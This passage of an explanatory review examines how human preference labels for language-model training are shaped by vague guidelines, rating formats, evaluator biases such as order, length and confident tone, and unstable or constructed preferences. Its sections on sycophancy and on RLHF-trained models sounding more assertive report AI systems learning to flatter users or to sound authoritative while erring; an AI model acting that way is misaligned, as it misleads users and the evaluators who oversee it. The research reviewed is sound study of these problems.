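I'd treat that word with some caution, because the evaluators had never seen the 21 principles and so can't have been defying them. GPT-4o's judgements are also open to dispute. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose between the same replies in Anthropic's data, they went against the supposed consensus 9% and 16% of the time. GPT-4o did so less than 1% of the time, as one would expect, since the consensus came from its own judgements. Some of the 28.9% probably reflects the judge or the choice of principles, and some reflects ordinary mistakes. The figure is better evidence that the principles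 don't describe how the evaluators chose than that the evaluators had no reasons for their choices.

We can learn more about those reasons from cases where the principles conflict. The researchers ranked the principles with the same kind of formula that ranks replies, counting a win for a principle whenever the human label agreed with it over another. In Anthropic's harmlessness data, rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty ranked near the top, and being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech ranked near the bottom, though no principle won every time. The labels didn't state this order of priorities, but a model trained on them could still learn it.

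For *Diverging Preferences* (2024), researchers read 100 disputed comparisons from each of two datasets and sorted them by the cause of the disagreement. Three of them then classified another 50 from each dataset to test the categories. Evaluators disagreed about how long a reply should be, how to lay it out and how much background knowledge to assume. For some requests, the choice was a matter of taste. Evaluators also disagreed about whether a model should refuse, and about which of two refusals was better.

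A developer could settle several of these questions in a few lines, for example by saying when a table is welcome or that a refusal should offer an alternative. On questions of taste, however, the developer may well want the evaluator's own view. The developer might therefore need to set a standard for refusals and ask for opinions about poems in the same guidelines, and state clearly where each approach applies.

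Evaluators as a group tend to prefer longer replies, but *Diverging Preferences* reports that individuals often differ about how much detail they want. An instruction about length would therefore override some evaluators' honest preferences as well as correct others who use length as a shortcut for judging quality.

### Whether the form of the question matters

Instructions to raters include the form of the answer as well as the wording. Developers usually ask raters to choose between two replies because they expect this to be easier and more reliable than rating each one. Dsouza and Kovatchev tested this with 33 people on a graduate computer science course and 720 pairs of replies from Anthropic's data, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Two people judged each pair twice, once by rating the replies separately from 1 to 5 and once by choosing between them and saying how large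 the difference was.

The instructions were deliberately generic and used the word "quality" without explaining it, although a one-hour training session had covered examples of helpfulness, harm and invented facts.

Choosing was no more reliable than rating. Weighted kappa, which treats near misses as partial agreement, was 0.43 for the choices and 0.48 for the ratings. The two forms also often gave different answers. When the researchers used a person's ratings to infer which reply she should prefer, the inferred preference matched her actual choice 60% of the time, counting "no preference" as a third possible answer. The pairs that caused strong disagreement in one form were mostly different from those in the other, with an overlap score of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

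Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two tasks may measure different things, and that very few pairs are ambiguous regardless of how people are asked about them. They may be right, since someone rating a single reply has to supply her own standard, while a second reply gives her something to compare it with. But the study lacks a necessary control, because nobody did the same task twice. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* often changed their choices even on identical comparisons, so much of the gap between ratings and choices could exist because people answer inconsistently. With two people per pair, a strong disagreement may also be due to chance and might not recur under any format.

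Switching from ratings to choices probably won't fix a vague question. The labels agreed about equally well in both formats, and evaluators had to define "quality" themselves in each.

### Finding the gaps before they reach the data

*Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (Kim, Kim and Aizawa, 2026) describes the usual remedy, a pilot round in which several people label the same items, compare their answers and revise the guidelines where they disagree. When a newcomer later disagrees with the reference answers, the project can retrain the newcomer or, preferably, clarify the guidelines.

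*Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (Ke, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed this procedure for seven commercial labelling tasks. Ten professional annotators first labelled about 50 items from each task. The researchers collected the annotators' questions, gave everyone the same answers and rewrote the guidelines. Five of the ten then independently labelled each of 1,500 items per task. The whole exercise cost $4,078.

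Even after the rewriting, kappa ranged from 0.39 to 0.84. It was highest for sorting bills into 31 categories and lowest for a yes-or-no question about whether a text revealed private information about a disease. The number of options evidently mattered less than how clearly they could be defined. Ke and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to genuine difficulty. That's plausible for a subject like privacy, but 50 items can't reveal every gap in the instructions, because a rare kind of case may not appear until the main round.

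A developer can look for gaps more widely by having several language models apply a draft and noting where they disagree. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, tried this on transcripts of tutoring sessions. Two experts had written a first set of labelling rules and then spent six months improving it in weekly meetings. The researchers went back to the first version and had six models apply it to 6,595 remarks. They took the remarks on which the models disagreed most and gave experts three ways to help:

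- edit revisions that a model had proposed
- answer a model's questions about the rules
- label the disputed remarks and explain why

Explaining particular cases worked best. After a model used those explanations to rewrite the rules, language models applying the new rules matched the experts' agreed labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for the rules from the six-month process. Answering general questions about the rules raised agreement to 60.5% at most. Experts may find it easier to say why a particular remark belongs in a category than to state a rule that covers every remark in it.

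The time saved is probably smaller than it looks, because the people giving explanations already knew the task well. The labellers were language models, and human evaluators might fill some gaps with common sense or forget rules that a model can reread every time.

*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) recommends that annotators record which guideline they relied on for each label, since most projects lose this information. These records would help a developer diagnose disagreements. If two people cite different rules for opposite labels, the rules conflict and need an order of priority. If both cite the same rule, its wording is unclear or one of them misapplied it. If neither can find a rule to cite, the guidelines don't cover the case. Mercor's request for written reasons could serve a similar purpose, provided that evaluators don't get the reasons from a chatbot.

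Guidelines usually need examples too, but examples can mislead evaluators. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) argues that biases in crowd-sourced datasets for testing language understanding begin with their creators' instructions. Other researchers had tried to avoid repetitive data by giving workers as little information as possible. Preference labelling could face the same dilemma. If every good reply in the guidelines uses bullet points, evaluators may conclude that the developer likes bullet points. Without examples, they must decide for themselves what a word like "helpful" means. Including several good replies in different styles, and a bad one with bullet points, would at least make that mistake about style less likely.

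Narrower questions help because people and models can answer them more consistently. "Does the reply criticise the user?" is easier than "Is this a good refusal?" But somebody still has to decide how to combine the answers. Buyl and colleagues note that adding principles leaves fewer pairs undecided but probably creates more conflicts, and that making principles more specific does the reverse. Some qualities are also hard to divide into narrow questions. Mu and colleagues expect their method to be harder to apply to tasks such as judging an essay. They suggest combining rules with human preferences, for example using rules to forbid slang and human preferences to judge whether the essay is coherent.

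### Whose judgement the rules contain

Detailed guidelines replace the evaluators' values with those of whoever wrote them. This is the main objection to them, but in a prescriptive project it's the purpose. Röttger and colleagues accept that encoding one belief can leave out people who don't hold it, particularly if marginalised groups had no part in choosing it. In OpenAI's experiment, the model that followed the written rules did well partly because the judges were researchers who knew those rules thoroughly. People outside the company might disagree with them about which refusals are needless.

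For many questions, this objection matters little. Guidelines that require a drug dose to be correct, for example, don't override anyone's values. The objection is stronger for replies about abortion or the limits of free speech, where a company's policy team has no special claim to be right.

Even there, vague instructions leave the decision to whoever happens to do the labelling rather than to the public. That may be a small group, as it was for Anthropic's early data. A descriptive project that represented a population would need dozens or hundreds of evaluators for each item. Röttger and colleagues mention one that collected opinions from 641 people but covered only 15 examples.

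Giving the vague question to a language model doesn't avoid the choice either. Mu and colleagues criticise *Constitutional AI* for using principles as broad as choosing the less harmful response, which leave the model to decide what counts as harm. *Constitutional AI* acknowledges that its principles were chosen in a fairly ad hoc way and says that a wider group of people should rewrite them.

One clear advantage of written rules is that people can read them and object. Tens of thousands of preference labels also contain priorities, but Buyl and colleagues had to reconstruct those in Anthropic's labels from the outside, using another company's model as the judge.

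## Biases in judging a response

A careful evaluator who knows what the developer wants can still have a cognitive bias that regularly leads her to make choices she would take back on reflection. Evaluators are entitled to prefer long, confident or neatly formatted replies, though people often call this a bias. Developers collect preferences partly to find out what people like.

### Telling a bias from a taste

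Suppose someone asks a chatbot when to prune a plum tree. Reply A says firmly to do it in midwinter, while the tree is dormant. Reply B says that summer is probably safer, because winter cuts can let in disease. An evaluator who knows nothing about plums picks A, then checks and finds that B is right. If she wishes she had picked B, A's tone misled her. But if both replies had been correct and she still preferred A after checking, her choice would reflect a preference for direct answers.

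An evaluator may value confidence for itself, or she may treat it as a sign of accuracy. If confident responses were usually more accurate, an evaluator who couldn't check the facts would do well to trust them, despite occasional mistakes. Her trust becomes a bias when it is stronger than the link between confidence and accuracy justifies, so whether she is biased depends on the models she is judging as well as on her.

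*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* uses much the same standard, describing biases as leading to decisions that people would not endorse "upon deeper reflection". It allows that evaluators who favour longer replies may just be rewarding informative ones, which happen to be longer. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a way to stop reward models from favouring length, but leaves open whether human preferences are independent of it. People usually prefer thorough explanations to vague ones, and some users ask for a long answer.

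The test works best for facts, because an evaluator can look them up. For layout or tone there may be nothing to look up, and an evaluator who still wants bullet points after thinking it over does prefer them. Researchers also seldom ask evaluators to reconsider. They more often change one feature of a reply and see whether people's choices change, which shows that the feature influences those choices but not that anyone would regret them.

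### The order of the replies

Hardly anyone would want a reply to win because it appeared second, so an effect of order is clearly a bias, though it seems to be small in people. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which added direct comparisons to a dataset of rated replies, annotators favoured the second reply by 5.1 percentage points. Ignoring ties, the split was about 52.6% to 47.4%, equivalent to a lead of 0.1 points in Bradley-Terry score. A reply whose true score was 1 point higher would win 75% of its comparisons when it came second and 71% when it came first.

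The annotators slightly preferred the second reply, perhaps because the reply they read last made a stronger impression. But the paper notes that stronger models may also have written the second reply more often. Showing the same pairs in reverse order would separate the two explanations. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) did this with human annotators, giving them 15 pairs of outputs for each instruction and then the same 15 pairs in reverse order.

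If a person sees the same two replies twice, with the order swapped, and picks whichever comes second both times, she has contradicted herself. Someone choosing at random would also do that on a quarter of the pairs, so it is more useful to compare how often she picks the second reply both times with how often she picks the first both times. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of LLM judges, the judges picked whichever reply came first in both orders on 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second on 4.2%.

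Developers can make an order bias fairly harmless by randomising the order of the replies in each pair. A preference for whichever reply comes second then favours no particular kind of reply, so it becomes random error. The bias does lasting damage only if one model's replies tend to appear in the same position.

### Confident and complicated language

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a reply's tone changes how accurate people think it is.

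One study examined what goes into an overall rating. Several models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowd workers checked each reply for ten kinds of error, such as going off topic, refusing a reasonable request or getting facts wrong. A different group rated the same replies from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they thought important. Because the groups were separate, looking for errors couldn't influence these ratings. Refusals lowered the ratings most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's text lowered them much less.

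The people checking for errors had trouble judging each type of error separately. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed them a reply to a different request, which made the reply off topic but no less accurate. The checkers still marked these replies as factually wrong more often, although their instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of the request. They probably decided that the reply was bad and then found fault with everything about it, which psychologists call a halo effect.

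For the main experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to sound authoritative, to sound unsure, to use simple words or to use technical ones. Separate groups again marked errors and rated quality, and a third group confirmed that the instructions had changed the tone. A change of tone might also change how many mistakes a model makes, so the researchers themselves checked 300 of the replies. The table leaves out refusals.

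| Tone the model was told to use | Factual errors according to crowd workers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Technical language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

As the tone of the replies became more confident, the crowd workers reported fewer errors and the researchers found more. The researchers found errors at 11 times the crowd workers' rate in the authoritative replies, and at less than twice their rate in the hesitant ones. The hesitant replies may have contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

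This looks like a bias rather than a preference, because the crowd workers were answering a question about facts, not saying which reply they liked. A worker who later learned that she had missed an error could hardly say that she had meant to miss it.

The researchers' own figures are less reliable than they look. The 300 replies were spread over five tones, with about 60 for each, so the gap between 12.5% and 24.6% could be due to chance. The researchers also knew what they were testing. But the conclusion that tone misled people doesn't depend on authoritative replies being less accurate. Crowd workers reported about a third as many errors in them as in hesitant replies, and the researchers' check makes it very unlikely that the real difference was that large.

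Haste probably played a part as well. The crowd workers earned £0.60 for checking a pair of replies, and their median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. That left little time to look things up on Google or Wikipedia, as instructed. Haste may explain why they missed most of the errors in every tone except the hesitant one, but not why the results differed between tones, since the pay was the same for all of them. Perhaps hurried workers saw less reason to check a confident reply.

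Technical language did not significantly change how many factual errors the crowd workers reported, but it seems to have made repetition harder for them to notice. They marked 3.2% of the technical replies as repetitive, while the researchers marked 15.2%.

Replies that people rated as more assertive or more complex also got higher quality ratings, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.53 respectively. These correlations alone can't show that people reward assertiveness, because a good reply may also come across as more assertive.

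Hosking and colleagues also found priming, in which doing one task can change how people do the next. After marking errors, the checkers gave each reply an overall score. In almost every category, their scores followed the errors more closely than did the scores of people who had never seen the list of error types. Priming may help an evaluator who has just looked for factual mistakes to give a score closer to the one she would endorse on reflection. But she may also neglect any quality that isn't on the list, or feel that she has to give a low score to be consistent with the boxes she has ticked. Developers prime evaluators to some extent whenever they include some criteria in the guidelines and leave out others.

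A little evidence suggests that models learn from human feedback to sound confident. At the same level of rated quality, replies from Meta's Llama 2, trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than those from Cohere's Command, trained on preference scores without reinforcement learning. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary because the two models differ in many other ways. Two of the three researchers also worked at Cohere. Still, the comparison suggests that a model can get good ratings without sounding so certain.

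### Length and layout

In *PRIMEAPE*, people chose the longer of two replies in 60.2% of comparisons, and LLM judges did so in 64.9%. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also found that chosen replies were slightly longer on average than rejected ones, but that length alone poorly predicted which reply people chose. Participants in Hosking and colleagues' experiment rated longer replies higher until the replies became repetitive. A preference for useful detail could explain all of these results.

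Length can influence experts too. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 carry out 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, and practising US lawyers compared the results. The lawyers preferred the version that was meant to be better 66.9% of the time. But that version was also longer in 99.3% of the pairs, so a lawyer could have matched or exceeded that rate by judging on length alone.

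Twelve of the lawyers then returned to pairs they had already judged. The researchers kept the excellent version of each document but replaced the weaker one, which had been shorter, with a new weaker version that was longer than the excellent one by about the same amount. If the excellent memo had 1,500 words and the old weaker one had 1,000, the new one would have about 2,000. The lawyers chose the excellent version in 43.7% of 300 judgements, down from 70.3%.

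Yang and colleagues use a simple model to estimate how much of the original lead went with length. Let $L$ be the advantage that comes with being longer and $Q$ the advantage from everything else. Reversing the lengths changes only the sign of $L$:

$$0.5 + Q + L = 0.703 \qquad 0.5 + Q - L = 0.437$$

This gives $L$ = 0.133 and $Q$ = 0.070. About two thirds of the excellent version's lead was associated with its length, and it would have won only 57% of the time against a weaker document of equal length. The estimate is rough because it is based on just 12 lawyers, and the drop could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 41 percentage points.

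Yang and colleagues say that this doesn't separate a length bias from a sound judgement of quality, because longer documents may contain more useful analysis. A model that has to write 2,000 words instead of 1,000 may well cover points it would otherwise have skipped. But in the original comparisons, lawyers preferred the longer version about as often when the gap was under 337 words (64.0%) as when it was over 961 (65.7%). If they were rewarding the extra analysis, they should arguably have preferred the longer version more often when the gap was larger. They may have noticed only which document was longer.

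To tell whether the lawyers had a bias, somebody could pad a memo with sentences that add nothing, have lawyers compare it with the original, then point out the padding and ask whether they stand by their choice. Those who had taken length as a sign of thoroughness would presumably change their minds.

Layout is even harder to classify, because it's often part of the task. Hosking and colleagues count it as an error if a reply ignores the format the user asked for. Law also has professional conventions for layout, so a lawyer who marks down a badly laid-out memo is applying the standards of her job. Before the comparisons began, Yang and colleagues revised the format of their documents twice on the advice of a lawyer with over 30 years' experience.

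A preference for headings and bullet points would be a bias if the formatting made evaluators think the content was more accurate or complete than it was. An experiment could show people the same sentences as plain paragraphs and as a list, then ask which version they prefer and how accurate each one is. If people preferred the list but didn't rate it as more accurate, they would just find it easier to read.

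### Agreement with the evaluator's beliefs

A person may prefer a reply because it agrees with her. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this bias in 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data. Crowd workers had judged replies to messages they wrote themselves, so a reply that agreed with the user usually agreed with the evaluator. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature affected the workers' choices when the other features stayed the same.

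Using all the features, the statistical model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs it hadn't seen, about as well as a large reward model. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthful replies were also more likely to be chosen.

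For several years, researchers cited such results to explain why chatbots flatter people. In October 2026, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues tested this explanation again on three sets of human comparisons in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They point out that agreement is often correct, as when a user says that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

A language model judged whether each claim by a user was valid, then scored the replies from 0 (strongly challenges the claim) to 6 (explicitly endorses it). In a check against labels from people, it agreed with the majority 92% of the time. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one. The Arena data are votes by users of the public comparison site, and Community Alignment is a dataset from annotators in five countries.

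| Claims by the user | Anthropic | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The effect that Sharma and colleagues reported shows up again, both in the same Anthropic data and elsewhere, but it's weak. The two replies were equally agreeable in 40% of Anthropic's pairs and 70% of those from Community Alignment. Much of the effect also comes from cases where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple story that evaluators generally prefer flattery.

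The Arena figure for invalid moral and interpersonal claims looks most like a bias. For example, a user might say she was right to read her boyfriend's messages because he had been quiet all week, then vote for a reply that agrees over one that suggests talking to him. Across all kinds of claim, the gap in Arena's data rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones, while in Anthropic's data it fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

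Still, she may have wanted comfort and recognized the reply as comfort. A label can't show whether she would endorse her vote a month later. A language model also classified which moral claims were invalid, and some users would dispute its classifications. Unlike Sharma and colleagues, Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not hold other features of the replies constant, so users may sometimes have preferred the agreeable reply because it was clearer or more detailed.

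They suggest that the three datasets differ partly because people took on different roles. Arena visitors vote for whichever response they like, whereas annotators on a project about values may consider what a good answer would be. If so, the wording of the task can bring out or suppress people's preference for responses that agree with them.

Warmth may also affect judgments separately from agreement. *Preference learning in shades of gray* found slightly more joy and love in the tone of chosen replies and slightly more anger in rejected ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that evaluators under strain might reward a soothing reply whether or not it endorsed their beliefs.

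Sharma and colleagues also tested whether people prefer a correction to a convincing reply that agrees with someone else's misconception. They collected 266 misconceptions and had a model write two replies to a user who believed each one. One reply convincingly agreed, and the other corrected the user and explained why. Crowd workers who were not that user chose between the two, without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The experiment did not test whether people favour replies that repeat their own opinions, although it is sometimes cited as evidence of that bias. Workers who chose the falsehood may simply have lacked the knowledge to judge.

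### Trusting a model that is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found in *Confirmation Bias* that giving evaluators time and a search engine can make them more confident in wrong answers. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, and give more weight to, information that supports what one already believes. An evaluator who knows that a model is usually right already expects its next answer to be right.

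Recchia and colleagues first reanalysed conversations from a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, which had found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that people did this by cross-examining the model. On a test of factual knowledge, however, people took fewer turns on questions they got right (4.5 on average) than on those they got wrong (5.6), and did best when they didn't consult the model.

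This suggests a much simpler strategy, which is to answer the questions you know and copy the model on the rest. Suppose a person knows 20 of 100 answers and guesses between two options on the others, so she gets about 60 right. The model gets 70% right, both on the questions she knows and on the rest. If she answers her 20 and copies the model on the other 80, she will get 76 right, more than she or the model would alone. She would do this without catching any of the model's mistakes by questioning it. Once the model knows everything she knows, this strategy no longer beats the model.

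Hard questions would lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers, so the turn counts don't prove that people worked this way. On a reading-comprehension test in the same study, where people had no time to read the whole story, the number of turns made no clear difference.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on subjects few participants would know: contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers, and the model was right on 75% of the questions. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the longer version of the paper, describes the earlier experiment in full. In that experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, talked to GPT-3.5 and could then revise their answers. Half of them first read arguments the model had written for both answers.

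People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after they talked to the model, but they would have done better by copying its answer every time. Those who had read both arguments scored 73%, against 69% for the others, and the improvement from talking to the model did not differ significantly between the groups. Reading the arguments made people defer less to the model. On average, people who hadn't read them moved towards the model's answer by the equivalent of going from 53% sure to about 85%, compared with 77% for those who had. Those who had read the arguments were also more accurate when the model was wrong. This is encouraging, but the team had not planned that analysis in advance, and these people's final probabilities were less accurate overall.

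The main experiment gave people much more time. The team hired 106 British freelancers to answer 48 questions each and paid them $17.50 a question. For each question, the freelancers estimated how likely each possible answer was, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave new probabilities. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using a chatbot, and gave final probabilities. The team told them in the instructions that the model was right most of the time but not always. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that might help them check its answer.

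The lists didn't help. Freelancers who had them got 73% of questions right, and those without them got 74%. After about 16 hours of research each, both groups did about as well as someone who had copied GPT-4's answers. One likely reason is that the lists weren't very good. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the truth.

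In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. One participant who had accepted a wrong answer said there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Confidence in wrong answers also rose among a later batch of freelancers, who could earn a further $15 for each correct answer, so poor incentives alone don't explain the increase.

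It can be reasonable to grow more confident in an answer after finding nothing that contradicts it. Suppose a careful person is 75% sure that the model's answer is right, and her research would expose 30% of wrong answers and never cast doubt on a right one. If she finds no contradiction, she should become 81% sure. If she finds one, her confidence should drop to zero. Averaged over all the wrong answers, her confidence should therefore fall to about 57%. The freelancers' average confidence in wrong answers rose, which suggests that they overlooked contradictions, explained them away or read too much into not finding any.

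Alternatively, the web may have misled the freelancers. Only 12 of GPT-4's answers were wrong, and it may have got those wrong because the most obvious sources support wrong answers. To rule this out, the team would have needed to randomly assign some people to do their research before seeing GPT-4's answer. A separate group of ten people worked without any AI and scored 73%, but the group is too small and varied to rule it out either, since two of them beat all 106 freelancers in the main experiment and two did very badly. The freelancers also used some judgement, since they moved towards GPT-4's answer less when it was wrong.

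This kind of bias may matter less for ordinary preference labels. When both replies come from the same model, an evaluator's trust in that model gives her no reason to favor either one. The risk is greater when she has to approve or reject a single answer, or when she gets advice from another AI system that she has learned to trust.

### Biases carried over from general psychology

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* lists other biases that could influence evaluators, mostly citing general research on human judgement. It warns that the categories overlap and that new ones may matter as the work gets harder.

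Two of the listed biases have some support from people's judgements of AI replies. *HelpSteer2-Preference* may have detected a weak tendency to be swayed by whatever comes first or last. DeepMind suggests that egocentric bias, or seeing things too much from one's own point of view, might lead evaluators to endorse replies that match their beliefs. The studies of agreement show that people sometimes do prefer such replies, but not that egocentric bias is the reason.

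The paper cites only work from outside AI for four more biases. One is self-enhancement, the tendency to see oneself in a flattering light, which could make an evaluator favour a reply that praises her question. This effect would be hard to distinguish from a preference for agreement.

Acquiescence, a familiar problem in surveys, is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. It seems unlikely to affect a choice between two replies, because there is no statement to agree with. It could matter more when evaluators answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reply is harmless.

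Risk aversion might lead people to prefer cautious replies. If this effect were strong, people should tend to choose refusals over other replies, but *Preference learning in shades of gray* found that whether a reply was a refusal did little to distinguish chosen replies from rejected ones.

The last bias is myopia, or caring too much about the near future. A student might prefer a reply that gives her the answer over one that teaches her the method, and regret it in the exam. A label recorded within minutes can't capture that regret, so a developer would have to ask her again after the exam.

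## Ratings given without a settled preference

The evaluator who trusted the confident reply about plum trees wanted correct advice, but a bias distorted their judgment. Evaluators also have to judge replies to questions they have never thought about, where they may have no preference to distort. Suppose a user asks whether it is wrong to keep an octopus in an aquarium. Reply A says that octopuses are clever and get bored in tanks. Reply B says that a good aquarium can care for one properly and that visitors learn a lot from seeing it. An evaluator with no view on the question still has to choose one.

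She might click for no reason. Her label would then be a non-attitude, an answer from someone who holds no opinion on the question. Or she might remember a film about an octopus that escaped from its tank, and pick A. That would be a constructed preference, one she forms as she answers, from whatever the question brings to mind. If the user had mentioned a school trip, she might have thought about children instead and picked B.

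The rater had no earlier preference in either case, so asking what she would endorse on reflection doesn't recover one. Thinking for longer could give her a preference, but which one may depend on what she happens to think about.

### Survey answers from people with no opinion

Philip Converse, an American political scientist, described the problem in 1964. Interviewers had put the same policy questions to the same people as many as three times over four years. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, when coin tosses would have produced 10 in 20. If a share $s$ of people have a fixed view and everyone else answers at random, the share who repeat their answer should be

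$$s + \frac{1-s}{2}$$

This equals 65% when $s$ is 30%, so on this reading fewer than a third of people had an opinion to report.

Converse tested whether they had instead changed their minds between interviews. If opinions drift, a person's second answer should predict her third better than her first does, because she has had less time to change. But the first answers predicted the third just as well. Answers about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing fitted the two-group model almost perfectly, and Converse put the group with fixed views at less than 20% of the electorate. The other questions fitted it less well, perhaps because some people had changed their minds. Converse called these unstable answers "non-attitudes" in a 1970 essay, according to *Philip Converse*, a biographical article.

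Zaller and Feldman (1987), in *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, describe an alternative to the random-answering explanation. Achen's view is that people have stable opinions but the questions are too vague for them to be sure what the questions mean. If this also applies to preference labels, the problem would be incomplete instructions.

Zaller and Feldman think that people hold several conflicting ideas and answer from whichever is most on their mind at the time. They used interviews with 457 Americans in May 1987, and with 360 of them again in June, on subjects such as whether the government should guarantee everyone a standard of living. The interviewers also asked what ideas each question brought to mind. Even the least informed people usually had something relevant to say, and across the two interviews about two thirds of respondents gave reasons on both sides. Pure guessing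 therefore seems less common than Converse's model implies, although asking people to stop and think may have prompted reasons they would not otherwise have thought of.

### Preferences that change with the question

Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), reviewed experiments in which people's preferences depended on how the researchers asked for them. In one, on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, gamblers considered pairs of bets such as this one:

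- 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips, and 1 in 12 of losing 24
- 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips, and 10 in 12 of losing 5

Each bet is worth 9 chips on average. People chose each one about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they asked more for the second about 88% of the time. Even among people who had chosen the first bet, 87% put a higher price on the second. Psychologists call this a preference reversal.

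This probably happens because naming a price draws attention to amounts of money, while choosing draws attention to whichever feature seems most important, here the chance of winning. Economists who suspected a flaw in the experiments repeated them with stronger incentives and extra controls, and still found reversals. According to Slovic, the effect finally went away in market experiments that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, all of which are rare in preference labelling.

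Preference reversals also occur without gambling. In another experiment, people chose between two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but cost more for each life saved. 67% chose the programme that saved more lives. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing, and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% of them would have chosen that programme.

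Wording can have a similar effect, called framing, even when the form of the answer stays the same. People choose differently when they hear about a 90% survival rate than when they hear about a 10% mortality rate, although the facts are identical.

Slovic quotes a joke about three baseball umpires that helps to distinguish constructing a preference from bias. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says that they "ain't nothing till I call them." A biased evaluator is like the first umpire, who has a real pitch to misjudge, while someone constructing a preference is like the third. In the casino, there was no reason to treat the gamblers' choices as their true preferences and their prices as the distorted version, so anyone who wanted to correct the error wouldn't know which answer to correct towards.

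A constructed preference can still be useful. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if an evaluator picks reply A in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably train on this as a weak preference. The preference becomes misleading when her choices depend on something the model shouldn't learn, such as the wording of the prompt. It may also be short-lived. Simon (2008) found that shifts in people's preferences during a decision had faded a week later in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another.

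If evaluators with no opinion click at random, their non-attitudes add only random error. Preferences that evaluators construct while rating can add systematic error, because people who read the same wording may all think of the same consideration.

### One greeting, three scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both problems in two public datasets. In the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people talked to 21 language models and scored the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each position as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show participants the number. In the second, PluriHarms, 100 people scored prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100.

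The team used software to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings, and called a person inconsistent if their scores for a pair differed by at least 15 points. This happened in 136 of 683 pairs from PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 from PluriHarms (35.7%). One PRISM participant wrote "Hello", received the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and scored the same exchange 10, 50 and 100. Another scored an accurate explanation about burying a geocache (a container hidden for a treasure hunt) 89 and 15.

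In 44 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, the prompt, reply and model were the same. The researchers read these cases and judged the most likely cause of each. They considered, among other things, whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about that kind of content.

| Type of content | Cases | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Measurement error | Genuine but unsettled preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
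| Greetings and other small talk | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Questions of fact | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of opinion or taste | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Moral and political questions | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Tasks such as creative writing | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 44 | 25 | 14 | 4 | 1 |

In a typical case of a constructed preference, the same person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one reading and evasive on the other. In one case of measurement error, a reply that merely repeated the user's sentence received scores of 47 and 1, probably because whoever gave the 47 hadn't read it properly.

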